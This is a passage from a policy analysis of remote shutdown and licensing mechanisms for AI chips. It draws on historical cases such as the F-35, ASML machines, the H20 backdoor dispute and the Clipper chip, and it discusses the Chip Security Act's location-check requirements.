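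Britain could tolerate the American key on its Thor missiles partly because it also had its own nuclear bombers. If the Americans refused to turn their key, Britain would lose the use of the Thors but keep an independent deterrent. The United States also still owned the warheads, so it was restricting the use of its own property. A state that put most of its AI chips under a rival's control would give up much more.

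President de Gaulle would not accept American nuclear weapons in France without a share in controlling them, so in 1959 the United States moved its nuclear-capable aircraft to Britain and West Germany. France tested its own bomb the following year. Even an ally, then, might prefer to do without the foreign equipment if it has a realistic prospect of its own arsenal.

The stockpiling problem also arises in nuclear command. As the Nautilus Institute points out, a government may not be able to send codes to its forces during a war, so it may have to unlock the weapons earlier and leave the decision to use them to whoever holds them. A Prover whose licences came from abroad would want a reserve for the same reason. It would probably ask for one during a crisis, when the Verifier would be least willing to supply it.

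### The F-35 and the missing kill switch

In March 2025 the United States temporarily stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Politicians in several European countries then asked whether Washington could also disable the F-35 fighters their countries had bought. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper *Bild* that talk of a "kill switch" was more than a rumour, but he offered no technical evidence. The Pentagon's F-35 office said that no such switch existed, and Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that the Americans could shut the aircraft down remotely.

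The buyers' dependence on the United States is much better documented. The F-35 needs spare parts, software updates and data files that help it recognise enemy radars, and most of these come through American companies or facilities. Even without a kill switch, the United States could make a buyer's aircraft gradually less useful by withholding this support, though the aircraft could still take off the next day.

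Even the American armed forces depend on the manufacturers for some of what they need to maintain the F-35. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the annual defence bill, has a section on carrying out the congressional auditor's recommendations on the technical data needed to sustain the aircraft.

European governments had alternatives to the F-35, including the Eurofighter, the French Rafale and the Swedish Gripen. Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 in favour of European aircraft. Denmark announced in October that it would buy 16 more F-35s, although President Trump had been demanding control of Greenland, a Danish territory.

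Denmark's choice suggests that a government may accept a great deal of foreign leverage if the equipment is good enough and the leverage works slowly. Licensed chips would stop within days or weeks of a refusal, leaving much less time to find a substitute. The F-35 buyers were also dealing with an ally, not with the state they expected to fight.

A newer dispute shows how hard it can be to establish whether a supplier is using its leverage. According to Newsroom America, Ukraine's President Zelenskyy said in November 2026 that restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, were weakening his country's defences against drones, and SpaceX denied slowing the service. Signed refusals that each state a reason could at least settle whether a Licensor had acted deliberately.

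### Machines that the owner might want disabled

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used to print the most advanced chips. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The report relied on unnamed sources, and ASML has not publicly demonstrated such a shutdown. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that owns the machines, has said publicly that an invader could not keep its factories running because they depend on foreign parts, chemicals and engineering support.

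TSMC could buy EUV machines only from ASML, so we can infer little from its purchases about whether it would have preferred to avoid ASML's control. It also had a reason to welcome a shutdown aimed at an invader, because TSMC would already have lost its factories by then.

In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of John Deere farm equipment from a dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. Some of it was taken more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that it had been locked remotely. They could still sell it for parts, and were reportedly looking for people who could bypass the lock.

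An owner has much less reason to object to a lock that works against thieves. Similarly, a state might let a rival refuse licences for chips that the state had reported stolen, long before it agreed to let the rival stop the chips in the state's main data centres.

Another dispute concerns the maintenance of ASML machines that China owns. These are older models than the EUV machines, and Chinese factories still need ASML's engineers to service them. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would restrict this work. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from doing so. Requiring permission for each service visit is a slow form of licensing by an exporter. China's main alternatives are to learn to maintain the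 machines itself or to build its own, and it has been trying to do both.

### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China, with reduced performance to satisfy American export controls. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip and provide supporting documents.

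The regulator gave two reasons in its notice. American legislators had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technologies for locating chips and shutting them down remotely were mature. The notice contained no evidence that the H20 had a shutdown mechanism. The regulator may have been referring to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has designed chips. He had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

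Chinese state media took up the accusation. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary that asked how it could trust Nvidia and called for convincing proof that the chips were secure. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, argued that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. It said that the H20 was neither safe nor advanced, and that readers could choose not to buy it.

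Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. It could not easily prove this because, as discussed earlier, changes to circuits and firmware can be hidden. The chips were in Chinese data centres, but an American company had designed them and approved their firmware.

Security was probably not China's only concern. The dispute helped Huawei and other Chinese chip makers, and it coincided with trade negotiations that involved export controls. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Two months later, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner, the government allowed three of the largest Chinese technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H20. Both chips are Nvidia's, so suspicion of American control can't fully explain the treatment of the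 H20. China seems to have weighed the risk of dependence against its need for computing power and decided differently for different buyers.

The case still counts against verifier-controlled licensing of Chinese chips by the United States. Beijing demanded an explanation over a lock that nobody had shown to exist, partly because American politicians had discussed one. A lock openly controlled by the United States would confirm what the regulator suspected. Unilateral proposals in Washington may also make a later treaty harder to negotiate, because Chinese officials could see it as the same plan.

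However, the H20 dispute doesn't show that China would reject every kind of licensing. Chinese officials had no agreed mechanism to inspect, and nobody had offered them control over American chips in return. They might respond differently to licences that China issued for its own hardware, or to a system in which each side could stop the other's chips.

Western buyers have reacted similarly to Chinese equipment. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, took an electric bus made by the Chinese company Yutong into a mountain, where outside signals could not reach it, and tested it there. Ruter found that Yutong had remote access to the bus for software updates and diagnostics, and could in theory use it to stop the vehicle, though there was no evidence that Yutong had tried. Ruter kept its buses and planned stricter security requirements for future purchases, along with technical barriers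 against unwanted commands. It could do this because a bus cut off from its manufacturer keeps running, but the same defence would not work against a lock that needs regular licences.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Five days after the Chinese summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* It addressed American policymakers as well as Chinese customers. Reber argued that a built-in means of disabling chips would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He accepted optional software that the owner controls, such as a service for finding or wiping a lost phone.

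Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can switch off. But the security concern also applies to treaty licensing, since even an openly agreed lock could have a flaw, or its key could be stolen.

Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. It was designed to protect telephone calls while letting American investigators listen in with legal authorisation. To prevent abuse, the government planned to split each chip's key between the Treasury and NIST, the US standards agency, so that neither could decrypt calls alone. Companies and civil liberties groups still objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a device whose keys were all held by US agencies, and the government eventually abandoned the chip.

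Clipper was built for eavesdropping, so it doesn't directly show whether people would accept a remote shutdown. It is still relevant to distributed licensing, because it divided each key between two parts of one government, which gives no assurance to somebody who distrusts that government.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia went further on location checks by announcing that overseas cloud companies must use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. These customers no longer have the choice that Reber emphasised. The system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

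### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some means of checking chips' locations, to detect whether advanced chips had been illegally diverted to countries such as China. The Act does not concern operating licences, and a chip that failed the check would keep working.

The strictest option is for the chip to answer a signal sent over the network. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip's holder can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless another device can answer with the chip's secret key. A chip that never goes online can't be located this way.

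The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says that the Act forbids kill switches, but the wording it cites only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring them. That wording would prevent officials from using the Act to demand a remote shutdown, but it would not prevent a manufacturer from adding a kill switch or Congress from requiring one later.

As of 9 December 2026, the Act was in the negotiated text of the annual defence bill but was not yet law. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed on 3 December to include it. He was the last legislator whose approval was needed, according to Faisal. The text was released on 8 December, and the House Rules Committee was due to consider it the next day, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg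 expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, gave the government up to a year to require a first set of mechanisms, until the end of the second year to assess stronger ones, and two more years to require any it considered appropriate. If the final text kept these deadlines and the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until late 2030. The requirements would also cover chips exported to friendly countries, so those governments' reactions may be a better test than China's of how states respond to foreign monitoring.

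The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America.

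Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But Nvidia's requirement for overseas cloud companies, announced less than three weeks later, makes his account more believable. CSET also concluded in September that location checks were feasible, though at a significant cost. It warned that the checks had serious shortcomings and would mainly produce leads for inspectors. To avoid conflicts of interest, it recommended that an independent organisation certified by the US government run the servers. A foreign owner might not consider such an organisation independent.

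In July, before the bill reached its final form, China's embassy in Washington objected to plans to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the defence bill. The embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, said that China firmly rejected "inserting negative content about China into the draft legislation" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He accused the United States of turning trade and technology into weapons. His statement addressed the whole package, which would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so it doesn't show whether Beijing would object to location checks on chips it was allowed to buy.

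American policy may soon provide a closer test of how states respond to such control. The Chip Security Act leaves out Foster's earlier idea of stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, but he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. If such a law covered exports, foreign governments would have to respond to a lock that they knew the exporter had imposed, not just one they suspected.
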